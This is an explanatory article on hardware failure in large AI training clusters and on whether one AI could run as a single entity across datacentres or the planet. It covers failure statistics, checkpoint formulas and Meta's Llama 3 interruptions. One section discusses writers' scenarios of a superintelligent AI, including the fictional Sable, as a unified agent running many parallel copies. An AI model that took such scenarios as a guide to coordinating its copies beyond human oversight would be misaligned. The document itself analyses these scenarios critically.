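# Hardware failure and data corruption in large computing clusters, and whether one AI could run as a single entity across them

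## What a computing cluster is and how its parts fail

A computing cluster is a group of computers that work on shared jobs over a fast network. The clusters that companies use to train and run large AI models contain thousands to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At that size, a memory chip, a cable, a whole server or some other part is nearly always broken, yet companies use these clusters for single calculations that last weeks or months. Some people expect that a very capable AI could one day run across a datacentre, or across the world, as a single entity. Whether it could depends in part on the engineering question of whether a large cluster can act as one thing when some part of it is nearly always broken.

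### From chip to region

The basic unit is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), largely from NVIDIA; Google designs its own and calls them tensor processing units (TPUs). Each server in a cluster is called a node and usually holds several accelerators, along with ordinary processors and network cards. Nodes stand in racks, racks fill a building, and cloud companies group neighbouring buildings into regions.

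Communication between GPUs is slower between racks than within one, and slower still between buildings. Reflection AI trained its Beam model in racks of a current standard type, each with 72 GPUs on 18 nodes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the rest of its rack, counting both directions, but only 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second with other racks, which is at least 18 times less. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that latency on Meta's network is about 7 times higher between racks in the same section of a building than within a rack, 15 times higher between sections and 30 times higher between buildings.

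*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes Google's TPU 8t, a training chip that comes in units of 9,600. By design, one network can link more than 134,000 of these chips, and Google's software can spread a training job over more than a million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, put the largest datacentre built as of May 2026 at the equivalent of 760,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with the record doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that one facility can run many workloads at once or serve several users, so the size of a site doesn't show the size of a single job. Reflection AI, for instance, used 6,144 GPUs for the first phase of Beam's training, which took about 22 days, and about 10,500 for a later phase of about four weeks.

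### How one model occupies many chips

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which chips combine with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. Beam has 501 billion of them, which take up about a terabyte at two bytes each. Training needs several times that much memory because the software keeps extra running totals for every weight. At 12 bytes per weight, a common allowance, the total is about 6 terabytes. A TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes of memory, so training Beam would require 28 of them just to hold the numbers.

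Engineers therefore split the model, and they usually combine several ways of doing it. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, describe the main ones:

- Tensor parallelism divides the weights of each layer among several chips, which must pool their partial results after every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, and the data passes from group to group.
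- Data parallelism makes several complete copies of the model, called replicas, and feeds each one different training data.

Pooling results after every layer requires the fastest links, so Reflection AI kept that traffic inside racks. Meta keeps each replica within one building or section of a building, and only the exchange between replicas crosses the slower links.

In each training step, every replica processes a batch of data, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction to each weight. The replicas add up their gradients over the network and apply the same update, so they start the next step with identical weights. A normal step takes about 20 seconds on Meta's largest clusters.

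In synchronous training, no accelerator can begin a step until every accelerator has finished the previous one, so each step takes as long as the slowest accelerator. If one chip in a cluster of 10,000 takes 10% longer than the rest, the whole job takes 10% longer, which loses as much work as switching off about 900 healthy chips. If a chip stops altogether, the whole job stops. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* quotes Amin Vahdat, who heads AI infrastructure at Google, as saying that "if any one chip fails, computation stops."

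Slowness is common, and broken hardware is often not the cause. Lin and colleagues analysed 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how fast each would have run if every worker had kept pace. Slow workers had delayed 42.5% of the jobs by at least a tenth. The main causes were uneven division of the layers, batches with texts of very different lengths, and pauses while the programming language cleared unused memory. Larger jobs were not slowed more, which suggests that randomly slow chips were not the main problem. Some of these causes have simple fixes. Reflection AI turned off automatic memory clearing and made every process clear its unused memory at the same moment, once every 50 steps.

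Serving, which means running a finished model to answer requests, requires much less coordination than training. The weights no longer change, so replicas don't need to be kept in sync, and each handles its own conversations. When a machine fails, the operator can send its requests to another replica. At Reflection AI, failed serving work moves to other machines, while a failure in the training program restarts the job. Replicas are also small compared with the cluster. Google now makes a separate chip for serving, the TPU 8i, and connects at most 1,152 of them in one unit.

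### What the other machines can observe

A faulty part affects the rest of a cluster through the messages it sends or fails to send. The easiest case is a crash failure, in which a machine stops and the others can notice. Some crashes leave a record. NVIDIA's driver, for example, logs a numbered error code when a GPU faults, and the operators of the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) rely mainly on those codes. More often, the sign of a crash is that the machine stops responding. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, by Ford, Labelle and colleagues, studied Google storage systems for a year and counted a node as unavailable once it stopped answering regular health checks.

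A node that stops responding may be dead, restarting or cut off from the network. Fewer than a tenth of these episodes lasted longer than 15 minutes, so Google's file system typically waited that long before it rebuilt the missing data elsewhere. A synchronous training job can't wait that long, and its failures are harder to locate because one dead chip makes all the others stall. Meta's engineers wrote a tool that finds the faulty server by tracing which processors are waiting for which. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

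Slow machines are harder to detect because they still respond to health checks. The only sign available to other machines is that messages arrive late. Engineers call these partial failures gray failures, and *MCCL* (2026) reports that those caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average. At 20 seconds a step, a failure of that length slows more than 200 steps.

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware, sometimes with a defect that factory tests missed, produces a wrong result without an error signal. The message containing the result still arrives on time and in the right format. In one case at Meta, the values of 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped above 10 million, and engineers had to trace the server responsible from the position of those weights in the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) treats such events as regular in the largest training runs.

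Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that it uses to repair a single flipped bit and detect many larger errors. A checksum is a short number computed from a block of data, used to check whether the block has changed in storage or on the network. Neither method detects arithmetic errors. If a chip multiplies two numbers wrongly and saves the product, the extra bits and the checksum will be computed from the wrong product and will match it.

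The broadest category is the Byzantine fault, in which a component keeps running but sends wrong or conflicting messages. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. A Byzantine node might report one value to one neighbour and a different value to another. Each message looks plausible alone, so the neighbours can detect the conflict only by comparing what they received. Silent corruption can cause this behaviour even in a machine that no one has tampered with. Byzantine faults matter for design because many procedures that machines use to agree on a value assume that each machine sends either correct messages or none.

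### How failures add up

A simple rule connects the reliability of one chip to that of a whole job. Suppose a chip runs for *m* hours on average before it fails, and its chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on its age. If we divide *t* hours into *k* short slices, the chance of a failure in each slice is about *t*/(*mk*), so the chip survives all of them with probability (1 − *t*/(*mk*))^*k*. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−*t*/*m*).

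Now take *N* chips whose failures have nothing to do with one another. The chance that all of them survive is the product of *N* equal terms:

P(no failure by time *t*) = exp(−*t*/*m*)^*N* = exp(−*Nt*/*m*)

A single chip with a mean life of *m*/*N* would have the same curve. So if the job needs every chip, its mean time between interruptions is *m*/*N*. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses *m* = 50,000 hours, just under six years, which gives the following.

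| Chips in the job | Mean time between interruptions | Chance of an hour without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 years | 99.998% |
| 72 (one rack) | 29 days | 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 49 hours | 98% |
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 72% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | about 2 in a billion |

The same rule applies to any part a job needs. *MCCL* cites an estimate that if each GPU's network link lasts five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs will have its first link failure in under half an hour. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026) calls a 0.01% failure rate "a daily guarantee" at more than 10,000 GPUs. If the rate is per day, 10,000 GPUs have one expected failure a day and a 63% chance of at least one. That chance passes 99% only at nearly 50,000 GPUs.

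The rule also confirms that some part of a very large cluster is always broken. Epoch AI assumes that 20 nodes fail every hour in a cluster of a million GPUs and that each takes a full day to replace. At any moment, 480 of the 125,000 nodes would then be out of service. Operators keep spares for this reason. Reflection AI runs its main job on 16 of the 18 nodes in each rack and less urgent work on the other two, which can replace nodes that fail.

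The least certain part of the calculation is *m*. Epoch AI got its 50,000 hours by dividing the GPU-hours of one Meta training run (16,384 GPUs for 54 days) by the 419 failures that interrupted it, not by observing H100s for six years. The figure therefore includes failures that the GPUs didn't cause. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) found that jobs on 1,024 GPUs at Meta averaged 7.9 hours between failures, or about 8,000 GPU-hours per failure, which is about a sixth of the figure in the table. The failure rate also varied over time, from roughly 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 node-days. For jobs on 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate an interruption every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours. Dividing by *N* is sound enough as a guide, but the result is not accurate to the minute, because *m* varies severalfold.

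The longer a job takes to recover from an interruption, the more machine time is lost. Engineers track this loss using goodput, the share of paid-for machine time that goes into useful work. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives Google's goodput target for the TPU 8t as above 97%. If a job is interrupted every 30 minutes, that target allows at most 54 seconds of lost time per interruption, including the restart and the work lost since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state. If it is interrupted every three minutes, the target allows about five seconds.

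### Failures that come together

Multiplying the survival chances together assumed that machines fail independently, but machines that share switches, power cables or cooling can fail together. Ford and colleagues call a set of machines that one such shared fault can take down a failure domain. In their data, 37% of node failures belonged to bursts, with each failure starting within two minutes of the next. Among bursts of ten nodes or more, only 3% had every node in a different rack. GPU failures are probably correlated too. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025), which uses seven years of records from the Titan supercomputer, starts from the expectation that neighbouring GPUs share heat and that the scheduler gives nearby GPUs the same jobs.

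Correlation between failures helps a synchronous job in one respect. For a given number of broken nodes, interruptions come less often than *m*/*N* suggests, because ten nodes that lose power together stop the job once, while ten separate failures would stop it ten times.

Spare copies protect less when the machines holding them can fail together. Epoch AI considers a job that runs on 1,000 GPUs for 60 days and keeps its state in the memory of several machines. It calculates that two copies would both be lost about once in 533 such runs, and all three copies about once in 2.3 billion. The three-copy figure comes from multiplying small probabilities that are treated as independent. But each rack in Ford and colleagues' study failed once every 10.2 years on average, or about once in 62 runs of that length, and three copies in one such rack would be only as safe as the rack. Epoch AI says its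 model leaves out power cuts, fires and earthquakes, and it expects engineers to favour nearby machines for the copies because copying to them is faster.

Putting the copies in different racks, buildings or regions protects them from a shared fault but adds the delays that Salpekar and colleagues measured. If the copies also keep changing, the machines need a procedure for agreeing on which version is current, and the messages in every round of that procedure have to cross the same distance.

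## Claims that one AI could span a datacentre or the planet

Even when every machine works, messages between distant machines take time to arrive. Many writers on advanced AI nonetheless describe a system that fills a datacentre or spans the world and acts as a single entity. They mean different things by "single entity", and each meaning poses a different engineering problem.

### Three meanings of "one entity"

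Machines form *one computation* when they all work on the same step of the same calculation, as in Meta's training jobs on 100,000 GPUs or a single copy of a model that runs on several chips. They have to exchange results constantly, so they need fast links and have to be close together. Every machine also has to be functioning.

Machines share *one state* when they all have the same current weights or memory, even if they are doing different tasks. Sharing one state requires enough network capacity to pass on every change, and a procedure for agreeing on the current version when a message is late or a machine drops out. Losing one machine matters less here because the others hold the same information.

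*One purpose* means that separate instances pursue the same aims. Each instance is a running copy of a trained model with its own conversation or task, and two instances may never exchange a message. The hardware only has to copy the weights accurately and run them correctly, and a crash loses at most the work of the instance that crashed.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if one instance of a model negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, they have identical weights but opposed aims. The staff of a well-run charity work towards one purpose but have no shared memory.

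### Writers who expect a single system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made claims of all three kinds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom writes that nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, while processors can communicate optically at the speed of light. Slow nerves limit how big a brain can get while "functioning as a single processing unit". He says an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet, which is a claim about one computation.

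Bostrom also imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour. This requires a standard format for memories, so he doesn't expect it to work between any two machine minds chosen at random, or among the first software emulations of human brains. Finally, a "copy clan" of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal would avoid the conflicts of interest that make human organisations inefficient. The common goal is part of the definition, and whether real copies would form such a clan is an open question.

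Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom distinguishes a group of cooperating minds from a single mind. He defines a collective superintelligence as a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" that together far outperform any existing system, as quoted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In another passage, quoted on organism.earth, he asks whether the internet could become more than the backbone of such a "loosely integrated" collective and house a "unified super-intellect".

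The difference affects performance. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, a collective needs tasks that can be split into parallel parts, and it generally has more communication overhead. In the guide's example of looking up a fact online, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed.

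Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out the physical limits on computers as large as planets, which enthusiasts call Jupiter brains. Sandberg suggests that so large a mind could stay unified in the way the human brain does, where fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level ones step in to regulate them. People feel unitary even though their conscious minds lag some of their own actions by several hundred milliseconds. Sandberg conjectures that more layers of this kind would allow much larger minds. The low-level parts wouldn't wait for the whole, and the top layer would work from a delayed summary of everything below, so the system wouldn't be a single computation in the strict sense.

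The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that identical digital copies can pool what they learn, which is again a claim about one state. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe a way to do this. Instances with the same weights can share averaged gradients, as replicas do in data-parallel training. They extend the idea to deployed AI systems. One future they consider contains "super-collectives" of very similar agents that share knowledge continuously over large distances and cooperate closely, which would combine one state with one purpose. They caution that a recording of what another agent did and saw may not be enough to learn good decisions from, because it can leave out the causal information that an agent gets by acting for itself.

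Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition describes a population, although the phrase sounds like one entity. *The Adolescence of Technology* restates that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, neither of which requires one computation or one state. Amodei also leaves open whether they would share one purpose. Amodei would worry first about the country's goals, but rejects the assumption that models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Amodei does expect similar flaws across many systems, because companies share training techniques and may derive all their systems from a few base models.

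*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a fictional AI called Sable that runs on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the scenario with a retelling of it, quotes the passage in which Sable thinks in vectors (long lists of numbers) at a hundred a second, for a total of over a trillion. A single stream at that rate would produce fewer than six million vectors in 16 hours. Reaching the total would take a hundred a second from every GPU, so Sable must be thinking many thoughts in parallel. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* confirms that about 13,000 parallel thought-processes work on mathematics while the rest gather knowledge and refine Sable's methods.

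Sable therefore needs one purpose and some way to share results, but its 200,000 GPUs don't have to run in step. In the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise describe minds that copy themselves and "trade experiences", and so share state.

### Writers who expect many systems

Other researchers doubt that advanced AI will be a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents. AGI here means AI that can do any task people routinely do. In the paper's example, one agent takes on a financial report and delegates the parts. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. Together they can produce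 a report that none of them could produce alone.

Tomašev and colleagues argue mainly from economics. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and demand grows for specialised agents and for software that sends each job to the right one. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. Such an economy needs none of the three kinds of unity, because its members can have different weights, different memories and competing interests. It could still acquire a single purpose, and they compare some groups of agents to corporations, which can have aims different from their members' aims. They also allow that the agents may be copies of one base model, which would make the patchwork more like Bostrom's copy clan.

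Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and call the picture of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from larger social units: primate groups, then language, then writing and bureaucracy. They expect the next one to grow like a city, out of billions of people and far more AI agents. The economist Glen Weyl takes a related view. He said in a talk that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent (reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*).

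The historical argument is suggestive but not strong. Primates and scribes had to form societies because they couldn't copy themselves or merge their memories, but software can do both. Evans and colleagues also cite their own experiments on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which found that these models produce internal debates between different perspectives and that the debates account for their greater accuracy on hard problems. But those debates take place inside one model, so they are better evidence for the value of varied viewpoints than for the value of separate systems.

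None of these objections concerns hardware. If they are right, a single planet-wide AI may never appear even if networks could support one.

### What these writers make of hardware failure

Sandberg discusses faults most directly. Heat and cosmic rays flip bits, and correcting an error uses energy even in an otherwise perfectly efficient computer, because the correction erases the wrong value. A large system would also need energy to repair physical damage. Sandberg judges the total energy needed to be relatively modest. One of the designs, a swarm of computers around a star, includes tiny machines that travel between the larger structures to fix them.

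Bostrom lists reliability among the advantages of machines. Neurons are less reliable than transistors, so a brain has to spread each piece of information over several neurons, and a digital mind might avoid that redundancy. But this compares only single components. A brain that stores information redundantly can lose a cell with little effect, while a synchronous job on 100,000 very reliable chips would still stop about every half hour.

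Genewein and colleagues argue that hardware need not limit how long an AI lasts, because its operators can restore a perfect copy on another machine. That works well for one instance with a recent backup. Restoring one part of a system is harder if the other parts have changed since the backup, because the backup no longer matches them.

Amodei's definition includes the response time of the physical world as a limit on speed, but it doesn't account for hardware failure. Neither Evans and colleagues nor the supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares discusses it.

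### How delay depends on distance and speed

Bostrom arrives at the size of a dwarf planet by requiring that a signal be able to travel between any two parts of a system and back within 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. In 5 milliseconds, a nerve signal moving at 120 metres a second covers 60 centimetres. Light covers 1,500 km in a vacuum, but only about 1,000 km in optical fibre, where it travels at roughly 200,000 km a second. The volume in the passage that AI Impacts reprints, 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, is that of a sphere about 1,050 km across. This fits the speed of light in fibre better than the vacuum speed that Bostrom gives alongside it, which would allow about three times the volume.

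The choice of 10 milliseconds is arbitrary, and the right limit depends on how fast the system thinks. Sandberg measures this with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

S is the number of steps each part completes while a signal crosses the system. A brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres a second and its neurons take about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1. For a chip in 1999, S was a hundredth or less. For Zeus, Sandberg's design for a computer 18,000 km across, S is about 40 billion.

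A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. Light travels 30,000 km in 100 milliseconds, so Sandberg puts the maximum size of a mind that runs at human speed at 30,000 km, more than twice the diameter of the Earth. The limit shrinks in proportion as the mind speeds up, so a single mind has to trade size for speed, although lists of digital advantages often include both. At the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expects, the limit falls to between 3,000 and 300 km. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that existing transistors could support thought 10,000 times faster than a human's. A mind that acted as a whole at that speed could be at most 3 km across, about the size of a large datacentre campus.

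### Two ways to split a model between continents

The same reasoning applies to a present-day language model. Two sites on Earth can be at most about 20,000 km apart. A signal takes at least 100 milliseconds to cross that distance in fibre, and longer in practice because cables don't run straight.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it needs each token before it can start on the next. Suppose the model has 100 layers, and engineers use tensor parallelism to divide every layer between the two sites. A layer typically has two stages, and the sites must pool their partial results after each. That makes 200 exchanges per token, and each has to finish before the next can begin. If both sites send at the same moment, an exchange takes one crossing:

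200 × 0.1 seconds = 20 seconds per token

A reply of 300 tokens would take at least 100 minutes.

Now suppose engineers split the model once, as in pipeline parallelism, with the first 50 layers at one site and the last 50 at the other. For each token, the output of layer 50 crosses to the second site, and the finished token crosses back so that the next can start. The two crossings add 0.2 seconds per token, which limits the model to five tokens a second, before counting computation time. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 225 words a minute, a comfortable reading pace. The chips can work on other conversations during the crossings.

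The time that delay adds to each token is the number of crossings multiplied by the distance and divided by the signal speed:

| Distance between sites | One crossing | Every layer divided (200 crossings) | Model cut once (2 crossings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.005 ms | 1 ms | 0.01 ms |
| 100 km | 0.5 ms | 0.1 s | 1 ms |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 1 s | 10 ms |
| 20,000 km | 100 ms | 20 s | 0.2 s |

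Delay is therefore no obstacle to one computation inside a datacentre. The speed of light sets a minimum delay between continents, so whether one computation can span them depends on how often its parts have to exchange results, which engineers can change. They currently have little reason to spread one copy of a model across continents, because five of Google's TPU 8t chips have enough memory for the weights of a model like Beam. Putting a complete copy at each site is easier, but the copies then have to share what they learn.

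### Delay between copies

Two sites 20,000 km apart cannot always have exactly the same state, because a change at one takes at least 100 milliseconds to reach the other. This delay hardly affects Bostrom's billion copies, which synchronise once an hour, or training, where one exchange between the sites would add 0.1 seconds to a step of about 20 seconds.

The amount of data is a tighter limit. If each of the billion copies recorded a megabyte of new experience an hour, the total would be a petabyte. Each copy would need to receive about 280 gigabytes a second to get all of it within the next hour, over five times the capacity of the link between one of Beam's GPUs and other racks. Averaged gradients avoid this problem because they are the same size however many copies contribute. For a model like Beam they would be about a terabyte, which the same link could carry in 20 seconds, but an average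 doesn't preserve the details of what each copy experienced.

Delay matters more when one change depends on another. Suppose both sites must approve every change to a shared record, and each change builds on the one before. Every change then takes a round trip of 200 milliseconds, so the record can change at most five times a second. Google's Spanner, a database that keeps one state across continents, cannot avoid delays of this kind.

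Once copies of an AI exist, they can share aims without exchanging messages, so delay doesn't limit how far apart they can be, but it does limit how well they can coordinate. For an instance that thinks 100 times faster than a person, a 200-millisecond round trip is like a 20-second wait for a reply, which is slow for a conversation but quick for an email.

On Earth, communication delay rules out a state that is identical everywhere at every instant. It also makes intercontinental computations that need hundreds of exchanges per token too slow to be useful, and it prevents a mind spread across a continent from acting as a whole while thinking thousands of times faster than people. It doesn't rule out a model split at one point between continents, copies that synchronise every hour, or any number of instances with the same aims.

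## Llama 3: a training run that stopped every three hours

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a language model with 405 billion weights on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The GPUs were in one building, and messages between them took tens of microseconds at most, but hardware failures made it hard to keep them running as one computation. During 54 days of the run, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for work such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

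Even so, the job spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant human intervention.

### What stopped the job

Meta's engineers sorted the 419 unexpected interruptions by cause:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| High-bandwidth memory attached to a GPU | 72 | 17.2% |
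| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance on a server | 32 | 7.6% |
| Memory inside a GPU chip | 19 | 4.5% |
| Control processor of a GPU | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Timeout of unknown cause | 7 | 1.7% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU cooling contact or sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
| Other (drives, power supplies, ordinary processors and so on) | 16 | 3.8% |

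GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the 419 interruptions, or 64%. The paper prints lower shares, 30.1% for faulty GPUs and 58.7% for GPU problems as a whole, but its percentages add up to only 95%. The counts add up to exactly 419, so they are probably right. Ordinary processors caused only two interruptions, although every eight-GPU server had two of these processors. A GPU was about 30 times as likely as an ordinary processor to stop the job, though two events are too few for a precise ratio.

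Epoch AI's round figure of 50,000 hours between failures comes from this run:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 interruptions ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption

GPU faults alone come to one per 79,000 GPU-hours, or one in about nine years of continuous use.

Meta has since made its GPUs more reliable. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. Faulty GPU computation fell to 7.4% of interruptions after engineers fixed specific faults and began to isolate misbehaving GPUs aggressively. High-bandwidth memory is now the top cause, at 22.9%. But the later job used twice as many GPUs, so it still stopped more often than Llama 3, about every 2.6 hours at eight GPUs per server.

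### From failure to restart

Meta kept the run going with checkpoint and restart, the standard method for long computing jobs. It works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, the GPUs write the job's current weights and running totals to storage that doesn't depend on any one of the servers. For Llama 3, each GPU wrote between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes, and the bursts briefly saturated the storage network.
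2. A part fails. The other GPUs soon need a result from it, and they stall.
3. Monitoring software notices the stall and looks for the faulty server. This can be hard. When a link between two GPUs in the same server fails, for example, the program often just waits for data and reports no error. Meta's software recorded recent communication between the GPUs so that engineers could see which transfers had not finished.
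4. The scheduler removes the faulty server and puts a spare in its place.
5. All the GPUs load the latest checkpoint, including those that never failed.
6. The job repeats the work it had done since that checkpoint and carries on.

The procedure is the same on much smaller clusters. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-weight model that trained on 480 GPUs in 60 nodes, with four more nodes in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and each time the team swapped in a reserve node and restarted the job from the latest checkpoint.

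Restarting every replica from one saved copy puts them all at the same step with the same weights, so they agree without voting. But one bad chip then erases the work that all the good ones have done since the save. In the Llama 3 run, a failure ten minutes after a save would have erased about 2,700 GPU-hours of work, and restarting would have taken more time. Still, Meta lost less than 10% of the 54 days, or under 130 hours, to 466 stops. That averages less than 17 minutes per stop, including both lost work and restart time.

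### How often to save

A job that saves often has less work to repeat after a failure, but it spends more time saving. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out the best compromise. Epoch AI gives a shorter derivation of the same result. Let δ be the time a save takes, M the mean time between failures and τ the working time between saves. The job pays δ once for every τ of work. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so it costs τ/2 of repeated work once every M. The share of time lost is therefore about

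L = δ/τ + τ/(2M)

Longer intervals reduce the cost of saving but increase the cost of repeated work. The total is smallest where its slope, −δ/τ² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives

τ = √(2δM)

At this interval the two costs are equal, and together they come to √(2δ/M).

Young applied the formula to an IBM 360/50 mainframe that ran for 14.7 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes. For a job that fails every 3.1 hours (186 minutes), as Llama 3's training run did, and takes one minute to save, the best interval is almost the same, at √(2 × 1 × 186) or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work then take about 10% of the time, not counting the time to restart.

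Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. If each save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 18) = 6 minutes, and the job loses √(2/18), or a third, of its time.

The approximation is weaker in this case because it assumes that a failure within any one interval is unlikely. Here, the chance of a failure during six minutes of work and a one-minute save is 32%. The job may fail several times before it completes one interval, or fail again while restarting. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) states the general condition that saving, downtime and recovery must all be short compared with the time between failures.

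Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, allowed for these repeated failures. The refined interval is

τ = √(2δM) × [1 + ⅓√(δ/2M) + ⅑(δ/2M)] − δ

as long as a save takes less than twice the time between failures. If the job has T hours of useful work to do and each restart takes R, its total running time is

M × e^(R/M) × (e^((τ+δ)/M) − 1) × T/τ

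The table compares the two methods for a one-minute save.

| | 3.1 hours between failures | 18 minutes between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval, square-root formula | 19.3 min | 6.0 min |
| Best interval, refined formula | 18.6 min | 5.4 min |
| Extra running time, simple estimate | 10% | 33% |
| Extra running time, full formula | 11% | 42% |
| Share of all machine time lost, full formula | 10% | 30% |
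| The same with a 10-minute restart | 15% | 60% |

The two formulas give similar intervals. Daly found that using the simpler one lengthens a job by less than 5% even in the worst case, so it remains a good way to decide when to save. But it doesn't predict well how long a job on unreliable hardware will take. Daly simulated a job with 500 hours of work, 15 minutes between failures, a 5-minute save and a 10-minute restart. The simple model failed entirely, while the full formula gave a run time of about 2,500 hours, close to the simulated result.

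Restart time doesn't affect the best interval between saves, because the job must restart after every failure however recently it saved. But with 18 minutes between failures, a 10-minute restart doubles the share of machine time lost.

The save time in these formulas is how long the job pauses, which can be much shorter than the time needed to write the data. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* describes machines that copy their state to local memory, resume work and send the copy to storage in the background. If the pause shrinks from a minute to five seconds, the simple estimate of lost time for a job that fails every 18 minutes falls from 33% to about 10%, with a save every 104 seconds.

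### Failure times on Meta's research clusters

The time between failures also depends on the cluster. Kokolis and colleagues studied 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters, one with about 16,000 A100 GPUs (the generation before the H100) and one with about 8,000. The records cover 4 million jobs and 150 million GPU-hours, so the average job used less than 40 GPU-hours, while the Llama 3 training run used 21 million in 54 days.

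The study gives both measured times to failure and projections for jobs larger than those clusters normally ran. Multiplying each time by the number of GPUs gives the failure rate behind it:

| GPUs in the job | Mean time to failure | Basis | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47.7 days | Measured | 9,200 |
| 1,024 | 7.9 hours | Measured | 8,100 |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | Projected | 29,500 |
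| 131,072 | 14 minutes | Projected | about 30,000 |

If the simple scaling rule held throughout, the last column would be constant. A job on 16,384 GPUs would fail 16 times as often as one on 1,024, or about every 30 minutes instead of the projected 1.8 hours. The two measured times roughly fit the rule when compared with each other, as do the two projected times, so the mismatch comes from a difference in failure rates, not job size. The projections assume an average rate that works out at 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, while the measured time at 1,024 GPUs implies 24.

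Repeated failures probably explain part of this difference. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, and each failure counted against jobs of that size. Some servers, which the researchers called lemon nodes, also failed repeatedly. Finding and removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. The scaling rule treats failures as independent, but a job that keeps returning to a bad server fails many times from one cause. Young had noticed that failures also clustered on mainframes, because people thought they had fixed the cause and hadn't.

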